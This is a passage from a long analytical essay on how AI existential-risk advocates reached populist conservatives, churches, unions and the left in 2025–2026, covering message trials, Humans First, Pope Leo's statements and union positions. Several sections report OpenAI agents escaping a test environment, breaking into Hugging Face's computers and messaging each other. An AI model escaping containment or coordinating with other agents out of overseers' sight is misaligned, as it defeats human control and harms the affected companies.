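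News coverage would have influenced some of them too, since AI was rarely out of the headlines in 2025. A control group would address both problems with little extra effort. Since a small team can't meet everyone at once, it could invite a randomly chosen half of the legislators first, then compare the two halves after three months, counting everyone in the first half whether or not they came. The second half would still be invited, but later.

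### Where the evidence conflicts

Extinction messages ranked last when researchers compared them with other messages, in two countries and by two methods. But studies that showed people an extinction message and measured its effect found that it shifted at least some opinions, and the face-to-face accounts are more optimistic still. These findings are compatible, because a person can find the extinction message the least compelling of four and still worry more about extinction after reading it.

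Time probably explains much of the rest. Seismic's respondents gave each message a few seconds, while the Harvard audience had an hour and a chance to object. An advertisement also has only a few seconds to persuade, so the rankings are a fair guide to advertising. A union conference or a Bible study group is more like the lecture, though people attend for other reasons.

None of the studies followed an organisation, and organisations make decisions over months, through meetings and votes. No one has tested whether people who join a campaign out of concern for children or jobs later support rules to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that near-term campaigns could get no further than parental controls and warning labels.

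### A trial inside a movement

A movement could settle much of this by letting researchers run randomised experiments within it. Extinction Rebellion's British branch has already done something similar, working with Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters on a field trial that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users (*Tell don't ask*, 2026). The trial compared urgent instructions with polite invitations to local climate events in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026).

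The best place to test messages about AI might be a large union with hundreds of branches. Researchers would randomly assign whole branches, because members of the same branch talk to each other. A third of the branches would hear a talk about extinction and loss of control, a third would hear one about jobs, and the rest would hear one on an unrelated subject, such as pensions. The same union member should give all three talks, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of trust in the speaker for the effect of the message. Every branch would then vote on the same motion, backing a law that requires independent tests before companies release powerful AI systems. The votes in the pensions branches would show how many branches would pass any reasonable motion a colleague proposed.

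If 30 percent of branches passed the motion after one AI talk and 50 percent after the other, the researchers would need about 90 branches for each talk to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That makes roughly 270 branches in all, which is a lot to ask of a union, though a national campaign would ask more.

A vote is only the first degree of adoption, so six months later the researchers would survey all the members, including those who missed the meeting, and ask them to rank AI against the union's other priorities. They would also count the money and hours that each branch had spent on the issue. They would then ask the branches whether they would instead accept a weaker law that gives workers notice of layoffs caused by AI but requires no safety tests.

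That last question could reverse the result. Suppose the jobs talk persuades half the branches, but half of those would settle for the notice period. That leaves 25 percent of branches holding out for safety tests. If the extinction talk persuades only 30 percent, but a tenth of those would settle, 27 percent are left holding out.

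## How the populist right and the churches responded to warnings about AI

Nobody has run a trial like that, but two large movements have already heard warnings about AI. On the American populist right, existential-risk advocates helped start a new organisation and worked through people the movement already trusted. In the churches, they mostly approached leaders and offered them experts, money and a platform.

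### Why some of the right was ready to listen

Joe Allen opposed advanced AI long before he worked with a safety group. He spent five years talking about transhumanism on *War Room*, the podcast of President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Spitfire News describes transhumanism as the idea that humans are merging with machines through AI, robots and smartphones. Someone who objects to merging with machines has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if it were harmless. Advocates who want to prohibit superintelligence can probably rely on such people for support, but those who hope to build it safely one day probably can't.

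Bannon has mostly talked about jobs and elites. According to Axios' *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), by May 2026 he had been warning Trump's supporters about job losses for more than a year. He has also backed the advocates' most ambitious demand. In October 2025 he and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *Scoop* quotes Bannon saying that the "Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers and "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy". This comes close to a warning of extinction, though it is hard to separate from his usual complaint about elites.

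Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, took up the subject of AI after reading stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves. Her best-known line, in The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, is that there are "more regulations on a ham sandwich" than on AI, a complaint people can share without having any view on superintelligence.

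Among Republican senators, Josh Hawley has come closest to sharing the advocates' worry. He has attacked transhumanism in speeches, and in 2025 he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Marsha Blackburn, who led the amendment against the moratorium on state AI laws, has focused on protecting children and musicians.

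Religion also helped make people receptive to warnings about AI. Many devout Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god", according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

### Humans First tries to include everyone

Humans First, which Allen helped start, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project. In March 2026 it held at least nine town halls, beginning with four in Florida. Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*, so the group reached Bannon's listeners through someone those listeners had known for years.

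Between 50 and 75 people came to one of the later meetings, at St. Michael's Church in Manhattan. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in a back corner. The speakers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and those companies' biggest investors, and suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. One man told Spitfire News that Soares and Yudkowsky's book had got him interested, but others talked about entry-level jobs, schoolchildren and patients who take their problems to chatbots. The meeting shows that an organiser can mention extinction to a mixed audience without putting people off, though this audience was already worried enough about AI to attend on a weekday evening.

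In Florida the group supported Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which would bar children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. The state senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote, and Kremer led a group to his office to protest. The protest took members' time, which puts it at the third degree of adoption, although the demand was about protecting children rather than preventing catastrophe. The bill also exposed a conflict inside the coalition, because enforcing it would probably require adults to prove their age with identity documents, and nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting said they worried about mass surveillance.

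A month after that meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that working with the left had been a good idea in theory but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work", because the two sides use different words and organise differently. The change left little role for Alex McCoy, who had led the group's left-wing coalition and argued for broad alliances in Transformer the same month.

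One failed experiment, only a few months old, is weak evidence against coalitions in general. But it suggests that people who agree on a demand may still be unable to work together in one organisation. Leicht, who prefers separate groups, would have expected this.

### The letter to President Trump

In mid-May the reorganised group sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 people, including Bannon and Kremer. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, so pastors probably outnumbered political activists. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. As with the declaration on AI, the signatories therefore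 included an existential-risk advocate.

The signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before companies deploy them. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, xAI and others had already agreed to let the government examine their most advanced models early. The signatories went further by asking the government to make testing compulsory and to have the power to refuse approval. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval, according to Axios.

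The signatories used nationalist language. They wrote that America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public, and that "America First" meant protecting Americans first. They compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that it could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

All three of those examples involve people misusing AI. Officials who wrote tests with only misuse in mind might never check whether a system would resist being shut down. Still, the demand lost less than most when it was put into populist language. A government with the power to block a release could use it against a system that nobody can control, and could add the right tests later. A law about layoffs or chatbot accounts would not give a government that power.

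The letter did not persuade Trump. Within a week of its publication, Fortune reported that technology billionaires had convinced him to back off an executive order on AI. By late September he was calling fears of AI going rogue a "hoax" and blaming efforts to limit the technology on a "conspiracy" by his political opponents, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

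### "A censorship power play"

The attack on Humans First began about half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, shared a critical essay online and called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced AI, called the essay "troubling".

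The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued in the essay that effective altruists had set up Humans First to sell their ideas to the right. He said their donors were all progressives from the San Francisco Bay Area, so they needed conservative faces and had sought out Allen to be one. He wrote that you can't change an authentic movement's ideology, "but you can change the wrapper on a product". The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, made a similar complaint. It said the wider effective altruist network had spent $5.9 billion over six years and had hired Republican lobbyists as "cover". That total includes general grant-making and political causes, so it is a poor measure of how much went into persuading conservatives about AI.

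Schachtel was right about the group's origins. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser who had worked for the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, confirmed that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which Humans First meant to repay from donations. The Washington Examiner traces early funding to Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First was independent before she joined, and that she didn't know who he was. The center said that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better.

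There is much less evidence for the claim that the conservatives were dupes. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and his five years on *War Room* support his denial. Kremer accused the critics of taking money from AI companies, but she gave no evidence that Schachtel had.

Leicht had predicted this accusation of astroturfing. The Center for AI Safety had helped create the group, so the group's only good answer was Allen's personal history. "Censorship" is a poor description of its main campaign, because a pledge to refuse donations doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A free-speech objection would have been stronger against the identity checks that Florida's bill might require.

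### China and the right

The prevailing view in the White House is that America will win the AI race by regulating lightly and overriding most state laws. A serious argument for this view is that if American companies had to wait for approval and Chinese companies did not, a Chinese company might release the more powerful system first, and Americans would face the same danger with less influence over it. Humans First can reply that companies could keep developing a system while officials tested it, so a short review need not delay them much. It can also argue that an AI system able to help someone make a bioweapon threatens Americans even if an American company built it.

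A ban on superintelligence is harder to defend on nationalist grounds, because it would need China's agreement. In *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, Greenfield (2026) concentrates on this weakness. He points out that the Future of Life Institute has proposed fellowships on US–China AI governance and that a Chinese researcher endorsed its declaration. He also attacks the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small group in Rome that wants a treaty with China and eventually a global body with exclusive control over dangerous AI research. The group is named after the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Greenfield thinks the "panic" about AI is being used to sell global governance, as he says happened with nuclear weapons and climate change.

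The links Greenfield lists do not show that China directs the movement. People who want two rivals to agree have to talk to both, as Norman Cousins did when he visited Khrushchev. Greenfield's proposal to regulate AI's actual dangers like those of any other product is fairly close to what Kremer's letter requested. His description of chatbots as struggling with simple commands was badly out of date by October 2026. But he has identified a demand that could easily drive away the advocates' new allies, because a populist who distrusts elites at home may well distrust an international agency even more.

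### The approach to religious leaders

The Future of Life Institute's main argument to religious leaders is that they have been left out. In *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the institute says that about 84 percent of people follow a traditional religion and complains that strategic discussions of AI largely ignore their views. Will Jones leads this work. His colleague Brian Boyd, who holds degrees in philosophy and theology, works with American religious communities, according to his staff profile, *Brian J. A. Boyd*.

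The institute lets its guests set much of the agenda. It has published essays by Buddhist, Muslim, Jewish, Catholic and Hindu writers on what a good future with AI would look like, with topics including attention, religious freedom and the right to refuse AI. Snow and colleagues would call this extension. In return, the institute gets introductions. In July 2025 Jones led discussions in Nairobi with 25 African bishops and archbishops, whom the All Africa Conference of Churches had invited.

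At a Vatican forum in October 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, urged the Church to distinguish useful AI tools from the "hubristic pursuit" of a digital god that people could lose control of. This is moral reframing, because it presents a technical worry about loss of control as a warning against idolatry. The speech wasn't an experiment, so we can't say how well the reframing worked, but Christians who already see AI as a false god would not find it strange.

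AI companies have approached the same leaders. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, traces the Vatican's talks with technology executives back nearly a decade. Anthropic has sought religious leaders' advice on how its chatbot Claude should behave. "There's some aspect of PR to it," Boyd said in the Arab Times (2026), though he also thought the companies had a moral obligation. Bishops who want to understand AI can therefore turn to advisers who want to stop superintelligence or to companies racing to build more powerful systems.

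### What Pope Leo has and hasn't said

In September 2025 Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, brought Tegmark together with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their working group appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a prohibition on superintelligence. Eight months later Leo signed his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

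The encyclical is mostly about what people do to each other with AI. Leo writes about work, concentrated power, war, the family and transhumanism. He calls for regulation, an international framework to curb the technological arms race and, at times, slower adoption. Existential-risk advocates would welcome all three, but the encyclical does not warn that an AI system might escape human control. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, was willing to forgive its treatment of work for the sake of an alliance against "reckless accelerationists", but considered its silence on existential risk a worse flaw. Leo may have omitted the subject out of caution, since popes write encyclicals to last for generations and a wrong prediction would age badly.

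Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more direct warning about safety at the launch. He told the audience that commercial pressure, pride and ambition influence people in his industry. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), he asked for outsiders who would "insist on safety".

In August, Leo returned to his own themes, telling Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Three days later he asked whether humanity might become the "victim of its own inventions", but *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) shows that his immediate concern was officials who let machines make decisions about human lives.

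Leo went further on 28 September, when a journalist asked him about catastrophic risks. He said he was not in "panic mode" but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". A month later he wrote that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) places that remark in the debate over autonomous weapons, so it is not clearly about superintelligence.

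| Statement | On catastrophe or loss of control | Other main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to Pope Leo, September 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence | Moral red lines for AI |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | No mention of superintelligence; a call to curb the arms race | Work, power, war, transhumanism |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure | Children, workers, unaccountable elites |
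| Leo to journalists, September 2026 | Fears of AI going rogue deserve action | Wider discussion with AI leaders and governments |
| Leo on weapons talks, October 2026 | Preference for systems people can control | Human decisions over life and force |

Advocates probably deserve only part of the credit for this change. Pope Leo named AI as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election in 2025, before Benanti's workshop. By September 2026 the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown, which would probably have impressed him even without the advocates' outreach. The outreach may have mattered more because it meant he already knew who the experts were when a journalist asked the question.

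The day after signing the encyclical, Leo also set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to a commentary with the same title, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The commission commits staff time, so it reaches the third degree of adoption, at least within the Vatican.

### Evangelicals, Southern Baptists and Latter-day Saints

Evangelical leaders mentioned loss of control a year before the encyclical. In May 2025 the Rev. Johnnie Moore launched a letter to Trump at an event in Washington where he and Tegmark shared a panel. The letter supported the rapid development of useful AI tools but opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Tegmark had drawn the same distinction at the Vatican. The letter avoided asking Trump to slow the industry down, which made it easier for his allies to sign.

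The National Association of Evangelicals has been more cautious about associating with the advocates. Its president, Walter Kim, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco were listed as speakers at the Future of Life Institute's assembly in September 2026, but agreeing to speak commits an organisation to even less than signing does.

The Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. They emphasised human dignity and asked Christians to approach the technology with hope, without fear or uncritical enthusiasm. The vote came a year before the first religious event the Future of Life Institute lists, so the institute is unlikely to have prompted it.

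Latter-day Saint leaders have had closer contact with the institute. In November 2025, scholars, technologists and religious leaders met at the church's offices in Salt Lake City to discuss how to respond to AI risks within their theology. Gerrit Gong, one of the church's twelve apostles, spoke, and Jones gave the welcoming remarks. The institute supports Organized Intelligence, the group that coordinated the meeting. The church has also kept its links with the companies, joining OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting described in International Business Times' *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*.

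When religious groups write about AI together, they warn about many threats at once. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) lists dangers to relationships, spiritual life, religious freedom, personhood, the environment and peace. Each tradition can find its own worry in the list, but a government official would struggle to tell which danger mattered most.

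### Messengers and congregations

The two movements needed different kinds of messenger. Bannon's listeners distrust institutions, so an institute's endorsement would have done little for Allen, who had earned their trust on air. Catholics and Latter-day Saints have recognised authorities, so a friar or an apostle can raise the subject at the highest level of the church. It is also hard to dismiss a pope as a front for someone else. But Leo has quarrelled with Trump over migration and the war in Iran, so if he also contradicts Trump on AI, his warning could sound like one more disagreement between them. The pastors who signed Kremer's letter, which praised Trump's leadership, are probably better placed to reach churchgoers who voted for Trump.

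There is little evidence that those churchgoers have changed their views. A pastor can sign a letter without consulting the congregation. The Southern Baptist resolution is better evidence because delegates from local churches voted on it, but it was about human dignity. Fortune's report that many Christians distrust AI concerns ordinary believers, but it does not show that an advocate or even a bishop changed their minds.

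The most direct attempt to reach congregations is in its early stages. According to AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, two non-profits supported by the Future of Life Institute are preparing discussion guides, short videos and reading lists for churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The non-profits have announced pilots but no results. In the G20 Interfaith Forum's June 2026 press release, *Religious Leaders and AI Experts Launch Summer Series*, Jones said that religious groups were rising to the task but "there remains much to be done". During the nuclear freeze campaign, congregations often heard the case for a freeze from their own members.

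## How unions and the left responded to warnings about AI

American unions were dealing with AI before existential-risk advocates approached them. Employers were using it to monitor staff, schools were buying it, and film studios wanted to copy actors' faces and voices. So the unions already had their own demands, mostly about who decides how employers use AI.

### The teachers' union

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) represents 1.8 million people in schools, hospitals and public services. On 1 June 2023, two days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the union passed a resolution titled *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution quoted the statement in full and asked governments for rules on privacy, security and misinformation, but none of its demands concerned extinction.

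In July 2025 the union set up an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to offer all its members free AI training, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). The companies are paying $23 million over five years, according to a hostile account, World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026).

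Less than a year later, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for tight limits on pupils' use of AI, as Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*. In July 2026 the union's convention passed a long resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It covers bargaining rights, companion chatbots, data centres' pollution and a tax on technology companies, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

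Weingarten soon went much further. In a September column, *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she wrote that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", a line quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. In a statement on 1 December, *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), she called for a pause on the most dangerous systems and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable with little human oversight. The statement is the clearest sign so far of an American union leader treating loss of control over AI as a union concern.

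| AFT text | On extinction or loss of control | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, June 2023 | Quotes the experts' statement on extinction | Rules on privacy, security and misinformation |
| Convention resolution, July 2026 | Nothing | Bargaining rights, protection of children, a technology tax |
| Weingarten's column, September 2026 | Extinction warnings are no longer science fiction | Safety as important as innovation |
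| Weingarten's statement, December 2026 | Humans must remain in control | A pause on potentially catastrophic systems, a ban on recursive self-improvement |

Events probably explain much of the change. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Weingarten's December statement cites warnings from people inside the companies. Existential-risk advocates also helped, since she had spoken at the Future of Life Institute's assembly five days before her column appeared.

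The AFT has reached the second degree of adoption if its president speaks for it, but its delegates have not voted for a pause. The union's work on AI is still mainly training, bargaining and rules for schools. In September it announced a privacy and safety standard with Microsoft that it calls legally enforceable (AFT, 2026). The World Socialist Web Site objects that the agreement excludes Copilot and Microsoft 365, that it expires after two years and that members never voted on it.

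Weingarten's statement is more convincing because she asked for a pause that could halt the most important work of OpenAI and Anthropic while both companies were paying for her union's academy.

### The AFL-CIO and the builders of data centres

The AFL-CIO, a federation that includes the AFT, has 65 member unions and nearly 15 million workers. In October 2025 it launched its first comprehensive programme on AI, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Its principles, set out in *AI in the Workplace*, cover surveillance, unsafe workloads, employers' use of workers' data and job losses. The federation's Tech Institute has focused on the same subjects, for instance by working with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, on *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

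The federation's president, Liz Shuler, has criticized AI in strong terms that an existential-risk advocate could use to mean something else. In April 2026 she called AI the "single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to Broadband Breakfast (2026), but she was talking about safety at work, privacy and job security. At an event with other union leaders that month, she described the race to advance AI without guardrails as "reckless and dangerous", as quoted in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

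The two sides have exchanged some support. The Tech Institute signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute signed *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter about employers' use of AI that the Tech Institute had helped to organise. Both sides also oppose federal bills that would override state AI laws, the unions because they want states to be free to protect workers, and the advocates because they want states to be free to regulate the most powerful systems. Weingarten and the head of the flight attendants' union answered one such bill with a "hard no" in *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

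The main resistance comes from inside the federation. In *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports that data centres accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction spending in July. An electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices to build them. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March, and construction unions have lobbied against moratoriums on data centres. When an official of the Virginia local defended data centres in the *New York Times*, the president of the office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against them.

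*The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that leaders who embrace AI also face complaints from rank-and-file members. The federation has members on both sides, and its leaders have avoided joining the campaign against data centres. Weingarten does not support a national moratorium on building them either, although she appeared beside Senator Bernie Sanders when he promoted one. Her proposed pause on dangerous systems would in principle harm the electricians less, but a long pause would probably also reduce demand for new data centres.

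### Actors, and a British draft law

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA spent months on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Its members won control over whether studios make digital replicas of them, and the right to payment when they do. In 2024 the union also endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safety plans and undergo yearly audits, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Few other unions endorsed the bill.

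SB 1047 was about catastrophes and would have done little for actors, so a narrow interest in their likenesses can't explain SAG-AFTRA's endorsement. But the endorsement required far less sacrifice from the union than the strike did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that he signed two bills on digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA had sought for its members.

British unions have also limited themselves to AI's use in the workplace. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British unions, published a draft AI bill that would make employers consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and let workers ask for a person to review those decisions. The bill would only regulate AI used to manage staff, so it would not stop a laboratory from training a system that nobody could shut down.

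### Sanders adds extinction to oligarchy

Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, first focused on AI's threat to jobs. In October 2025 his staff on a Senate committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, which warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They got this figure by asking ChatGPT which tasks in official job descriptions a machine could do. ChatGPT's answers are a poor basis for a forecast, but the report established Big Tech oligarchs as the villains.

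In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and, last on his list, "our very survival as human beings on this planet". He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passed AI legislation. Three weeks later, standing with union leaders, he talked about truck drivers and about billionaires who want to replace workers. The American Federation of Teachers' account of that event doesn't mention extinction either.

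By September, extinction had become the main concern. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) began with messages that OpenAI's escaped agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective." He then announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

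"I am not a computer scientist," Sanders wrote, "but here is what I have been told." He cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Amodei, Elon Musk, OpenAI itself and more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies. He also planned a briefing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026). Most of the people he quoted build AI for a living, and their warnings, especially those from billionaires, supported his charge that billionaires were being reckless.

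That testimony also connects the danger of AI to Sanders's long-held view that a few rich men should not decide what happens to everyone else's jobs. If the same men say they can't fully control what they are building, they are also gambling with everyone's lives, and the public has an even stronger claim to decide. When McCoy linked extinction to concentrated power, it was unclear whether breaking up the companies would make anyone safer. Sanders's ban avoids this problem because it would apply regardless of who owned the system. His Senate office says the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

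In a Senate speech on 1 December, Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he moved from the economy, privacy, democracy and children to the future of humanity. He also told Congress that recent local votes against data centres had sent an "unmistakable message". He overstated what the votes showed, since people may vote against a data centre only because of their electricity bills.

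The Progressive Democrats of America, a group that urged Sanders to run for president as a Democrat in 2016, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus in Congress, has gone further by sponsoring the ban with Sanders. But the journalist Brian Merchant, who writes about workers who have lost jobs to AI, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". AI safety advocates and the left have also opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the challenger Sanders had endorsed.

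### Socialists who disagree about their allies

Dan La Botz, a socialist writer, took the warnings at face value in International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026). He compared the dispute to the fight over nuclear energy in the 1950s and noted that it had put Sanders on the same side as Steve Bannon and several heads of AI companies. He wrote that the danger had not yet produced a mass response and concluded, "We have a new movement to build." He doesn't raise the question of which class such a movement would belong to, which E. P. Thompson's Marxist critics would have asked.

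The World Socialist Web Site called much the same set of allies a "red-brown alliance", meaning one between the left and fascists. Both publications descend from Leon Trotsky's Fourth International, so their readers have much doctrine in common, but that doctrine evidently doesn't settle whether to share a platform with Bannon.

In a column for a project of *The Progressive* magazine, Nam (2026), a student at Duke University, told readers to ask their representatives what plan they have for an AI catastrophe. Nam also runs an interview series with AI safety researchers, so the column is better evidence that a left-wing magazine will publish such warnings than that the left accepts them.

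### Whether extinction talk is advertising

Many critics on the left think the warnings serve AI companies, because investors who hear that a product might end the world will conclude that it is enormously powerful. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and those who predict paradise both mistake text-generating software for the beginning of a superior mind.

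In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, the tech critic Karl Bode applied this to the Hugging Face break-in. He cited security experts who found that the agents took inefficient routes, repeated work they had already finished and produced large amounts of nonsense. A computer scientist he quoted was "wary of jumping to 'rogue AI'" because the models had not developed an agenda of their own.

The best reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that many of the people giving them have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger in the early 2000s, before there was a product to advertise. A campaign to ban superintelligence would also be an unlikely way to promote it. The agents were clumsy, but they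 still got out and broke into another company.

The critics are right that companies can profit from a frightening reputation. Amodei can be sincere and still run a firm that gains from seeming to control the future. Fortune (2026) also argues that when people say a model has "gone rogue" or "escaped", they can forget that a company built it and failed to contain it. Existential-risk advocates could concede this without weakening their case, and doing so would even help them, since Ketelaars found that messages do better when they blame a specific organisation.

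### Present harms and the people giving the warning

Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and surveillance. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio acknowledged that some colleagues see the danger of losing control as a distraction. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that individuals can worry about both, and Weingarten called for a pause without dropping any of her union's demands on children or jobs. Organisations have less time to spare, so the objection would be stronger if a union had let a bargaining bill die while it worked on superintelligence, but this does not seem to have happened.

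A more personal objection is to the community the warnings come from. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the roots of these beliefs to eugenics and argue that the beliefs drive both the race to build superhuman AI and much of the alarm about it.

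Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes what she calls a cult. She says its believers expect to upload their minds, merge with machines and hand the universe to a successor species, and that its billionaires want a world in which ordinary people are superfluous. She finds it all "bonkers" but thinks it dangerous to ignore, because the believers now hold power.

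Maréchal's description fits some people who are building AI much better than it fits those trying to stop them, since people who want to ban superintelligence are not trying to hasten its arrival. A warning can also be correct even if the people who first gave it hold odd or objectionable views on other subjects. The critics' own advice has enough in common with the ban that an existential-risk advocate could endorse it. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to stop trying to build an all-purpose intelligence and instead make systems for defined tasks, which they say engineers can properly test.

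Part of the objection still holds despite this reply. Many of the advocates came from effective altruism, technology money paid for much of their work, and some of them want a pause only so that someone can build superintelligence safely later. A teachers' union might reasonably ask which future it is being invited to protect. The advocates would do well to answer before anyone asks, because a union that learned from a hostile article that some of them hope for superintelligence would feel used.

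### Who owns the machine

Much of the labour left cares more about who owns AI than about these warnings. Merchant says many people in the labour movement see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance, a tool that gives managers more power over workers. If they are right, the remedy is to change who controls it, through bargaining, taxes or public ownership.

Neither public ownership nor breaking up the companies would by itself prevent loss of control of AI. The left can fairly reply that private competition is a large part of why companies build so fast, so a public owner might at least be able to stop building.

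The objection is much harder to answer if engineers solve the problem of control, because somebody would then command a superhuman system that does exactly what it is told. Sam Altman himself has said that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used such a system to impose a worldview on everyone. Technical safety research does nothing to prevent that. The AFT's convention resolution does not address extinction, but it covers this danger at length.

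### Going to the union hall

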